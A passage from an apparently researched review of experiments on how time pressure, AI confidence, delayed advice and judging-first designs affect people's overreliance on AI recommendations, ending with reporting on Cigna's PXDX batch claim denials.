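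The rejection figures are weaker evidence of checking than they appear, because the label covers any AI output that left no visible trace in the programmer's next steps. That includes suggestions that programmers forgot or never read, as well as those they examined and decided against.

The experiment's purpose also limits what it can show about time pressure. Padmakumar and colleagues took it as known that time pressure increases reliance, citing the pathology and face-matching experiments among others, and used the two time limits to test whether their score would detect the increase. If the score had not differed between the time limits, they would have had reason to blame the score rather than the assumption, so treating the score's success as proof of the assumption would be circular.

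Chance decided which programmers got one hour, so the difference can still count as evidence if there are other grounds for trusting the score. Two findings provide some. Twenty of the programmers rated sample steps that GPT-5.2 had written as substitutes for their own AI use, and they gave over 60% of the steps at least 4 out of 5 for being reasonable. The score also fell, as it should, when the researchers replaced some AI steps with human ones. But the alternative workflows are only a model's estimates for an average person, and the older measures of reliance did not differ significantly between the groups.

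It is also unclear how much pressure the one-hour limit created. The group given four hours took only 17% more steps, a difference that was not significant, and reported nearly the same mental demand. Many people in that group may have finished early.

Handing over more work under a tight deadline could be sensible, and the offloading score doesn't account for whether the AI's code was right. The closest measure of whether participants checked the code was a ten-question quiz about how the finished program worked. Higher offloading went with poorer understanding, but the correlation was weak (−0.145). It reached −0.440 only when the researchers excluded the 30% of participants who combined fairly high offloading with good understanding, a group they had picked out because it didn't fit the trend. Several people in that group had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build.

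Interviews with two of the programmers who had high scores and poor understanding suggest what can go wrong. Their programs included features they didn't know had been added, and they had asked for a "typical" version of a feature without checking how the AI interpreted that. The researchers relate understanding to the offloading score, not the time limit, so these lapses can't be attributed to the shorter deadline.

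### Three to nine minutes to check the literature

A doctor who doubts an AI's recommendation may need evidence that isn't in the case notes. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) studied that kind of search without any AI advice. In Australia, 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses answered 16 clinical questions, such as whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago could start nicotine replacement. They answered first from their own knowledge, then again with a search engine similar to PubMed, which returned articles but no recommendation.

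Each search had a limit of three, six or nine minutes, and every participant worked under all three limits. The researchers chose these limits because clinicians in an earlier study had needed about six minutes per question. After each question, participants rated the time they had been given, and the researchers grouped answers by that rating. "High" pressure means the participant felt short of time, and "low" means they felt they had more than enough.

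| Time pressure, as rated by participants | Right before searching | Right after searching | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

Searching helped almost three times as much when people felt they had plenty of time. (The paper's abstract gives gains of 6% and 32%, which don't match these counts.) People who felt rushed corrected fewer wrong answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones.

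The ratings make it hard to tell how much of this is due to time. Under the same limit, someone who searches a difficult question without success will feel more rushed than someone who finds a clear answer in two minutes, and is also more likely to answer incorrectly. Answers in the high-pressure group were already 5 points worse before anyone had searched, which suggests that the group contained harder questions. Comparing the three time limits would avoid this problem, because the researchers assigned them at random.

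The gap grew from 5 points before the search to 24 after it. For question difficulty alone to explain this, the harder questions would have to be slightly harder to answer from memory and much harder to search for. Time therefore seems likely to have had some effect. If so, a few extra seconds would do little to help a doctor who needs outside evidence to judge a recommendation.

The rise in right answers that became wrong also bears on the pathology experiment. These participants had no recommendation to anchor on, yet when they felt rushed they more often abandoned a correct answer after reading part of the evidence. Researchers testing AI advice under time pressure could see the same rise and attribute it to the advice, unless they included a group that reconsidered its answers without advice.

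## Giving more time to the cases where the AI is unsure

Even if extra time helps people catch an AI's mistakes, the total time available is limited. A reviewer with 700 seconds for 40 invoices has an average of 17.5 seconds for each, and can spend longer on one only by spending less on others. Rastogi and colleagues proposed allocating time according to AI confidence, the AI's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right, so that the reviewer gets more time for the cases where that estimate is low.

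### The rule and its assumption

The derivation starts from the accuracy formula given earlier, except that the two agreement rates now depend on t, the number of seconds spent on a case:

accuracy(t) = P(agree | AI right, t) × P(AI right) + [1 − P(agree | AI wrong, t)] × P(AI wrong)

Time affects how often the reviewer agrees with the AI, but not how often the AI is right. (The equation as printed in the paper drops the "1 −", which would give her credit for accepting wrong answers. Someone who accepted everything from an AI that is right 60% of the time would then score 100%. The paper's appendix uses the correct form, so the slip doesn't affect the rule.)

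Nobody knows in advance how likely the AI is to be right on a particular case. Rastogi and colleagues therefore use its confidence as a substitute and sort the cases into two groups, low and high. Average accuracy is then

(share of low cases) × (accuracy on them at t_low) + (share of high cases) × (accuracy on them at t_high)

and the two times have to fit the budget:

(share of low cases) × t_low + (share of high cases) × t_high = average time per case

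The rule assumes that more time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. If so, the best plan is to give every high-confidence case the minimum time and divide the rest among the others. With half the cases in each group and a minimum of 10 seconds, each low-confidence case gets (17.5 − 0.5 × 10) / 0.5, or 25 seconds. If only a quarter were low-confidence, each would get 40 seconds.

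Compared with giving every case 17.5 seconds, the rule gives more time to low-confidence cases and less to high-confidence ones. Under the assumption, neither change can reduce accuracy, so making both can't either. The same reasoning applies to a plan that assigns 10 or 25 seconds at random. This proves only that the rule does no worse than these alternatives, and it may not do any better.

Rastogi and colleagues justify the assumption by imagining a reviewer with no time, who can only accept the AI's answer and so is as accurate as the AI. As she gets more time, her accuracy should move towards what she would achieve alone. The assumption holds if she is better than the AI on the cases it is unsure about and worse on the ones it is confident about.

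The second half is a strong assumption, because it means checking a confident answer does no good on average. The rule can work without it, as long as an extra second does more good on an uncertain case than on a confident one. Rastogi and colleagues also advise keeping the minimum time above zero, in case the AI's confidence is misleading.

### Testing the rule on 40 students

Rastogi and colleagues tested the rule with 479 people on Mechanical Turk, using the same task of predicting whether students would pass or fail. Each participant judged 40 students. The AI's confidence was 0.75 or more for 20 of them and lower for the other 20.

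This time the AI had only seven of the ten facts in each student's record. The missing three were weekly hours of study, hours out with friends and whether the student had extra educational support, all useful for predicting the result. The participants saw all ten, so they had information the AI lacked, as an experienced employee might.

The AI was right on 60% of the students overall and on 70% of those where its confidence was high, so it must have been right on half of those where its confidence was low. It therefore made ten errors at low confidence and six at high confidence. The last column of the table gives the correction rate for the ten low-confidence errors.

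| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all 40 cases | Right when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, rule | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, rule and confidence label | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.9% | 43.8% |

(The printed group sizes add up to 480 rather than 479.)

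No group with the AI was more accurate overall than the group without it, although the unaided group had 43% more time. All the human groups scored slightly higher than the AI's 60%.

The groups differ much more in the last column. In the constant-time group, seeing the AI's wrong answer cut the correction rate from 61.8% to 36.4%, a loss of about 25 points. The rule alone recovered one of those points. The rule plus a label marking the AI's confidence as "low" or "high" recovered 7.4 points, or about 29% of the loss. The labelled group corrected significantly more of these errors than the other groups with AI (p = 0.003).

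Those 7.4 points amount to about three-quarters of a case per person. If nothing else had changed, they would have raised accuracy over all 40 cases by 1.9 points, but the labelled group finished only 0.4 points above the constant-time group. The shortfall may be noise. It would also arise if the label made people reject more of the AI's uncertain answers in general, including correct ones, since half of those answers were right.

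### Why the rule alone made little difference

The conditions seem to have suited the rule, because unaided people answered correctly in most of the low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong, and they almost certainly beat its 50% accuracy on low-confidence cases as a whole. Yet when people had 25 seconds, they answered 61.8% of the cases the AI got wrong correctly without its help, and 37.5% with its answer on screen. Lack of time can't explain that gap, because both groups had the same amount. Participants had again heard that the AI was 85% accurate, so misplaced trust may account for much of the gap.

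The extra time also helped less than the team's first experiment suggested it would. The gain in that experiment was about one percentage point per second, which would imply seven or eight points from 7.5 more seconds, but the reversed predictions were probably easier to spot than the AI's own errors.

Even an effect of that size would have been hard to see in overall accuracy. With a 7.5-point improvement on the ten low-confidence errors and an equal decline on the six high-confidence errors, each person would catch an average of 0.75 more of the former and 0.45 fewer of the latter. The net gain is 0.3 of a case in 40, or less than one percentage point. Judging by the published test statistics, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least two or three points between groups.

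Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the rule may also have led people to underrate the AI, because they had extra time only for its weakest answers. The researchers had expected people with 10 seconds to accept nearly all the high-confidence advice, but the group with the rule alone agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the constant-time and random-time groups. They report less of this problem in the group that saw the label.

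Nobody measured trust directly, and a four-point difference is less than one case per person, so this could be chance. But it would be enough to explain the overall result. If the additional rejections were split evenly between right and wrong advice, they lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, while the better correction of low-confidence errors raised it by 0.3. The net loss of 0.5 points matches the gap between this group and the constant-time group.

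The experiment can't show whether the label would have worked without the extra time, because no group had the label and a constant 17.5 seconds. The rule had almost no effect without the label, so the label may account for most of their combined effect.

However, other research gives little reason to expect a label to help much. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw confidence scores followed confident recommendations more than unsure ones, but didn't make better decisions because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. It also describes an experiment in which hedged answers made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

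### When the AI is confidently wrong

Under this rule, reviewers spend the least time on errors that the AI makes with high confidence. If a fraudster copied a trusted supplier's invoices closely enough to convince the AI, the reviewer would also spend the least time on the fakes.

In the student experiment, neglecting these errors probably did little harm. Unaided people with 25 seconds got only 29.8% of the six right, which is worse than guessing, presumably because the records pointed to the wrong result. The published agreement figures imply that people working under the rule corrected about a fifth of them. The rule would do more harm in a task where a careful reader could spot a confident error.

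The gain or loss from giving unsure cases more time depends on where the AI's errors fall. The next table covers 40 cases, with AI errors in 16, and assumes that people reject 50% of wrong advice when they have 10 seconds, 57.5% when they have 17.5 seconds and 65% when they have 25 seconds. These rates are close to the trend in the first experiment.

| Errors at low confidence | Errors at high confidence | Errors caught, constant time | Errors caught, rule |
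|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

The rule achieves nothing if the AI is wrong equally often when it is confident and when it is unsure, and it does harm if the AI is wrong more often when it is confident. Even with perfect sorting, the rule catches only about one more error in 40 cases.

The AI's confidence doesn't have to be accurate for the rule to help, as long as it puts the cases in roughly the right order. The AI in the student experiment was overconfident. Its stated probabilities on high-confidence cases averaged about 0.88, but it was right on 70% of them. It was still wrong more often on low-confidence cases, so its confidence was of some use for sorting them.

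That AI was a simple statistical model that calculates a probability for every answer. With a language model, an employer might just ask how sure it is, and the answers vary widely in quality. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875.

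Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of probabilities and was right more often when it stated higher ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. It put almost all its answers either near 25% or above 80%, and was badly overconfident on several kinds of question, so a reviewer following the time rule would rush through many of Flash-Lite's mistakes. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and those may be easier for a model to recognise than a subtle error in an invoice.

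A small model's stated confidence can be useless for sorting cases. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The information may still exist inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a well-calibrated internal estimate of their accuracy, but their stated confidence doesn't follow it. An employer with access to the model's internals might therefore sort cases better than one who can only ask the model how confident it is.

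Too little confidence is also a problem if people can see it. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people rejected more good advice from an underconfident AI, so its help improved their accuracy less.

Another approach is to correct the AI's confidence using cases that people have checked. *Careful Judge* (2026) uses this approach to decide when to ask a human, and its method kept average risk below its targets. But in one set of tests with a 5% target, a version of the method sent 60% to 75% of the cases to people, so reviewers would save little time.

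### Whether people can improve on the AI's uncertain answers

The argument for the rule also requires people to be better than the AI on the cases it is unsure about. Rastogi and colleagues gave people this advantage by hiding three facts from the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people against OpenAI's GPT-5-mini without giving them such an advantage. The questions covered expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception.

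On the cases where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while unaided people were right 28.4% of the time. Extra time could make people less accurate on cases like these if it moves them from the AI's answer towards their own. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy to 38.3%, but mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. They also tended to anchor on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

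Xu and colleagues then let people decide the low-confidence cases and the model decide the rest. This scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was too similar on its right and wrong answers to identify those questions. On the deception tests, that confidence predicted errors no better than chance. The participants were members of the public with no special training, so experts might have added more. None of them worked under a time limit that varied with the model's confidence.

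Evidence on the AI's confident answers supports the rule more strongly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people judge whether statements were true or false after seeing an AI's probability. When the AI was confident, people were less accurate than if they had simply followed it. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those cases alone and give people the uncertain ones, which is equivalent to setting the rule's minimum time to zero for confident cases.

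People in that experiment also put in less effort when the AI was confident, even though no timer required it. Reviewers who can see the AI's confidence and pace themselves may already roughly follow the rule. Rastogi and colleagues had no group that divided its own time, so they couldn't test whether imposed times work better than self-pacing.

Showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases added almost nothing to their accuracy, so an employer worried about anchoring could hide it in those cases and lose little. All of this assumes that the AI's probabilities are accurate, and people add less as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4o. They later estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people would still get a substantial, though much smaller, share of the cases, but the best combination of people and AI would barely beat the AI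 alone.

### Radiologists and mammograms

No later experiment seems to have varied experts' time according to the AI's confidence. The closest example is breast-cancer screening in which AI determines how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Sweden's MASAI trial, about 90% of examinations in the AI group were read by one radiologist with AI support instead of the usual two. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that, among the trial's 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 per 1,000 in the group with two readers and no AI. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the reading workload was 44.3% lower in the AI group.

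Experts can evidently do much less reading this way without finding fewer cancers. But the radiologists also saw the AI's findings, so the trial doesn't separate the effect of allocating readings from the effect of the advice. The student experiment similarly doesn't separate the effect of time from the effect of the label.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 119 radiologists in Germany who could choose for each examination whether to use an AI system. The system tagged mammograms it considered clearly normal and raised an alert if a radiologist found nothing on one it considered highly suspicious. The radiologists set their own pace, and their median reading time was 16 seconds for images tagged normal, 30 for untagged ones and 99 for those with an alert. The tag may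 explain only part of the difference, because images tagged normal are also easier to read and the researchers couldn't time readings without AI.

The quick readings may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among examinations that the AI considered normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 when they used the system and 25 in 107,164 when they didn't. If they had found cancers at the same rate with the system as without it, they would have found about 36 instead of 20, so they may have missed cancers in up to 16 women whose images were tagged normal. But the numbers are small, and the groups differed because radiologists tended to use the system on examinations that looked normal. On the other hand, 204 women were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist accepted an alert on an image that the radiologist had first judged unsuspicious, though the second reader might have caught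 some of those cancers anyway.

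## Delaying the advice or asking for a judgement first

In the German screening programme, the AI raised an alert only after a radiologist had looked at an image and found nothing suspicious. An employer can delay advice like this without deciding which cases should get more time. Researchers have made people wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, or give their own answer first. Each measure should get people thinking about the case before the AI's answer can anchor them.

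### A slower algorithm

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) varied how quickly an algorithm responded in simple visual recognition tasks. When responses were slow, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. Interviews suggested that people often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

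A delay could also change how much people trust the AI. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found that people trusted slow algorithms less, apparently because they think prediction is easy for a machine and don't take effort as a sign of quality. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people may instead mistake a slow answer for a better one.

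Park and colleagues found that a delay led people to follow good algorithms more and bad ones less. This fits better with people using the time to assess the advice than with a general change in trust, which would have moved reliance on both in the same direction. But the reduction in following bad algorithms, which is the effect that matters for catching errors, was the weaker of the two. The study also compared whole algorithms, so it doesn't show whether a delay helps people catch the occasional mistake of a good one.

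### Waiting, asking and deciding first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared all three measures. On Mechanical Turk, 199 people saw photographs of meals and had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrates.

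Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three "cognitive forcing functions", which are meant to interrupt quick, intuitive judgement. Depending on the function, they waited 30 seconds while the screen said the AI was processing the image, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or made a decision first and could then revise it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. Its third row is derived from the published averages.

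| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Three forcing designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs lowered the overreliance rate by 16 points (p = 0.003), and people caught about three times as many of the AI's mistakes. They still got far fewer of those cases right than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a loss of 5 points on good advice nearly cancelled a gain of 19 points on bad advice. That loss could easily be due to chance, but it shows that a measure can lose its benefit if it makes people even slightly less likely to take good advice.

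The benefit also depends on how overreliance is measured. If it counts only the cases where people chose both the AI's ingredient to remove and its replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. Each design had only about 130 decisions in which the AI was wrong, so the experiment could have missed a difference of ten points. The designs differ much more clearly in how much time they take. The whole study took an average of about 35 seconds per question, including the questionnaires, so a 30-second wait is very long for this task. A click takes almost no time, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends an extra click as one way to slow people down. But people don't see the advice unless they click, so a button can reduce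 overreliance without making anyone examine the advice more carefully.

People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer who chooses a design by asking staff which they prefer might therefore pick one that lets more errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Their results support this for the full decision, where correct answers on wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% in people high in the trait and from 3% to 6% in the others. But both groups improved by similar amounts in choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations,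 particularly among people low in need for cognition.

### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied when 19 veterinary radiologists saw AI advice. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after giving provisional answers. The output showed the AI's confidence in each finding, with a red flag if it was 60% or more. A panel of 10 to 13 radiologists provided the correct answers.

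| | Advice-first | Judgement-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Right when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Right on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

"Clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. Judging first made people less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy was about the same in both groups.

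The red flags allow an unusually direct test of anchoring, because findings with 59% and 60% confidence are almost equally likely to be present, but only the second gets a flag. Advice-first radiologists reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. The judgement-first group reported 25% and 40%, although they first answered without seeing any flags and rarely changed their answers afterwards. Much of their increase therefore probably reflects the X-rays themselves. The advice-first group's increase was 13 points larger, and that difference is a better estimate of the flags' effect on answers than the group's full 28-point increase.

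The effect came mostly from less serious findings. Radiologists who saw the advice first reported 76% of flagged non-critical findings, compared with 65% in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Experts may check more carefully when a mistake could kill the animal, but Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs confirming.

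Judging first did not seem to take longer, which surprised the researchers. But the radiologists' average times ranged from about one minute per image to over six, so an experiment with 19 of them could easily have missed an extra minute per image.

### Ignoring good advice after a first answer

One objection to judging first is that people who have committed to an answer may disregard the AI's advice. The best evidence for this comes from the radiologists. The judgement-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with it. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. The judgement-first group also found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% for the advice-first group.

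Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes effort, much as an interruption does. Overconfidence could add to the problem. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

Other experiments show that people who answer first don't always ignore advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast and then moved an average of 41% of the way towards a personal AI's recommendation, and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people changed their answer about half of the time when they disagreed with the AI. The veterinary radiologists may have been more stubborn because they were experts, or because reconsidering an image meant going back over a long list of findings.

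### When a first answer doesn't protect people

People can also give up a good first answer when the AI contradicts it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to read witness testimonies and rate the probability that a defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave its own rating, always low or high. Their first experiment had 150 participants and three cases, and the AI contradicted the testimonies in the third.

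On that case, 66% of the judgement-first group were right before they saw the AI's rating. Only 37% of the advice-first group were right when they gave a judgement after the rating had been shown and then taken off the screen, so removing it did not undo its influence.

But the judgement-first group's accuracy fell from 66% to 43% when they saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or modify it. The advice-first group's accuracy at the same step was 34%, which was not significantly different from 43%. The table shows what people chose when they could see the AI's wrong rating.

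| | Right rating | "Medium" | AI's wrong rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Judgement-first | 43% | 43% | 14% |

Few people adopted the AI's rating. Many more settled on "medium", which made them wrong in a way that the overreliance rate misses.

Choosing "medium" may have been reasonable, because the AI had been right in both earlier cases, nobody had told participants how accurate it was, and it now flatly contradicted the testimonies. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so the AI may have caused only part of the fall.

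The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, with testimonies that pointed more clearly to one verdict. The AI was wrong on three cases. The judge-first group's judgements before seeing the AI's advice were again better than the advice-first group's. When the testimonies suggested innocence, the judge-first group's average guilt rating was 18 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 28 in the advice-first group. When the testimonies suggested guilt, the averages were 80 and 71.

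With the AI's wrong ratings on screen, 31% of the judgement-first group and 30% of the advice-first group answered all three cases correctly. This is a strict standard, since someone with a 68% chance of being right on each case would meet it only 31% of the time. The judgement-first group gave their first answers on the 100-point scale and their final ones on the three-point scale, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy they lost. Still, it gives little reason to think that recording a first answer is enough to protect people from bad advice.

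The evidence on good advice is less clear. In the first experiment, 63% of advice-first participants were right on both cases that the AI had rated correctly, compared with 35% of judgement-first participants, who had not yet seen the AI's ratings. The second experiment found no significant difference. Neither comparison shows how well people used good advice after judging first.

### Waiting, thinking or committing

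Any benefit from these measures could come from the wait itself, the thinking people do during it or the commitment to a first answer. Most of the experiments don't separate these explanations. In the meal experiment, people could study the photograph while they waited, so the 30-second delay also gave them time to think. Hiding the photograph until the wait ended would have isolated the effect of waiting. Asking people to decide first also required them to think, so that design doesn't isolate the effect of commitment.

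*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) comes closer to separating the effect of a pause from the effect of committing to an answer first. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Everyone gave an answer before seeing the AI's. After each case, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was high, the AI sometimes forced a pause, and these pauses reduced overreliance. A pause can therefore help even when people have already given their own answer, though it may also have signalled that the advice needed checking.

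Timing the pauses to people's trust makes sense because doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Doctors with low trust had the opposite problem, rejecting 68% of correct diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 40% otherwise. Explanations supporting the AI's answer helped with this problem, but pauses did not. This suggests that people who distrust an AI need reasons to believe it more than they need extra time.

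An employer would struggle to copy this system because workers rarely learn the right answer immediately after each case, and stopping to rate their trust would take time. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour, but their estimates were not accurate enough. Personality tests look no more promising, since Swaroop and colleagues found only marginal links between personality traits and overreliance. Their later method of planting wrong recommendations was better at identifying people who rely heavily on AI, but reviewing the planted cases also takes time.

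In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of productive thinking from that of delay in a study of 398 people writing essays about the four-day working week. One group could use a standard chatbot from the start. A second group began with a chatbot that guided their thinking but did not write text for them, and they unlocked the standard one by stating a position and developing at least one argument for it. A third group also began with the guiding chatbot, but a timer unlocked the standard one regardless of what they had written. Each person in this group waited as long as a matched person in the second group had taken to unlock it.

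Everyone then worked without help to find errors in passages written by AI. People who had unlocked the chatbot through their own work checked the passages faster than those who had waited for the timer. They spotted errors about as well and classified them better. They spent longer writing than people who had the standard chatbot from the start, but their total time did not differ significantly because they were faster on the second task.

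These results are weak evidence that thinking helps more than waiting alone. Su and colleagues recruited the timer group later as a separate sample rather than assigning people to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed. The timer group also had a helpful chatbot and an essay to write while they waited. The checking task measured how well people assessed new passages, not how well they resisted an answer they had already seen.

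Showing people only part of an answer is another way to make them think, but it may help less than giving them a complete answer to check. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial AI solutions than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw complete solutions.

### When the extra seconds come out of other cases

In the experiments by Buçinca, Fogliato, Agudo and their colleagues, a delay on one case did not take time from the next. Swaroop and colleagues tested asking for a judgement first under time pressure. This reduced overreliance but added 14 seconds per case. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people with a ten-minute deadline did worst when they got access to the chatbot late.

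Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) created a more realistic queue in *Algorithm Reliance*. In five-minute rounds, participants recommended jokes to simulated customers who arrived at random and had to wait their turn. Participants were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when customers arrived quickly. Delaying the advice in this setting would make customers wait longer, but the study examined the effects of workload and the algorithm's quality and did not test delaying the advice.

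If judging first slows a reviewer down, she has to catch a larger share of the errors in the cases she reaches to make up for the cases she doesn't. Suppose the invoice reviewer has 700 seconds for 40 invoices and the AI is wrong on 12. With the advice on screen from the start, she spends 17.5 seconds on each invoice and catches half the errors, or six. If judging first takes a third longer, she reaches only 30 invoices, and the AI's recommendations on the other ten are accepted unchecked. The 30 she checks contain about nine errors, so she has to catch two-thirds of them to match the original six.

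In the alien task, people under time pressure rejected about five bad recommendations per shift, whether they judged first or saw the advice first. If the aliens they left untreated had received whatever the AI recommended, people who judged first would have caught no more of the AI's errors than people who saw the advice first.

An employer could delay the advice without reducing the number of cases reviewed by keeping the time per case fixed. The reviewer might have 20 seconds for each invoice and see the AI's label after the first eight, which she could use to read the file. But she would have less time to weigh the label, and when Cao and colleagues shortened the time for revision, people followed the AI's suggestions less. If she responded the same way, she would accept fewer wrong labels but also fewer correct ones.

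## Evidence from workplaces and how far the experiments carry over

Time pressure at work usually comes from a daily target, a growing queue or a manager who compares reviewers' speed, rather than from a countdown on each case. Workplace records can show how much automated advice reviewers accept under these conditions. They rarely show how much of the accepted advice was wrong, because finding out would require a second, independent check of closed cases.

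### Signing off insurance claims in batches

The most extreme figures come from health insurance. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by the American insurer Cigna. An algorithm compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal records, they denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate.

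Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

The records don't give an agreement rate, because they count only denials and leave out any flagged claims that doctors decided to pay. They also don't show that haste caused the denials. Doctors received monthly scorecards of how many PXDX claims they had cleared, which may have encouraged them to hurry. But former employees said the system didn't show doctors the patients' files, so even with a full minute per claim, a doctor would have had little more to read unless she looked up the file. A longer time limit alone would not help her or the invoice reviewer who accepts "high risk" without opening the invoice.

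Some of the denials were wrong. Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test for a Maryland physician, who appealed until an outside reviewer ruled in his favour, seven months after the test. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. ProPublica later reported that a congressional committee had written to Cigna about PXDX. For comparison, the committee cited the success rate of about 80% for appeals against a different kind of denial, under Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans for older Americans.

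If PXDX appeals succeeded at the same 80% rate, 1,000 denials would lead to 50 appeals and 40 reversals. The other 950 denials would remain untested, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. People with a good case are also more likely to appeal. The committee asked Cigna for its figures on PXDX appeals, but those figures would narrow the range only slightly.

### When accepting the advice means more work

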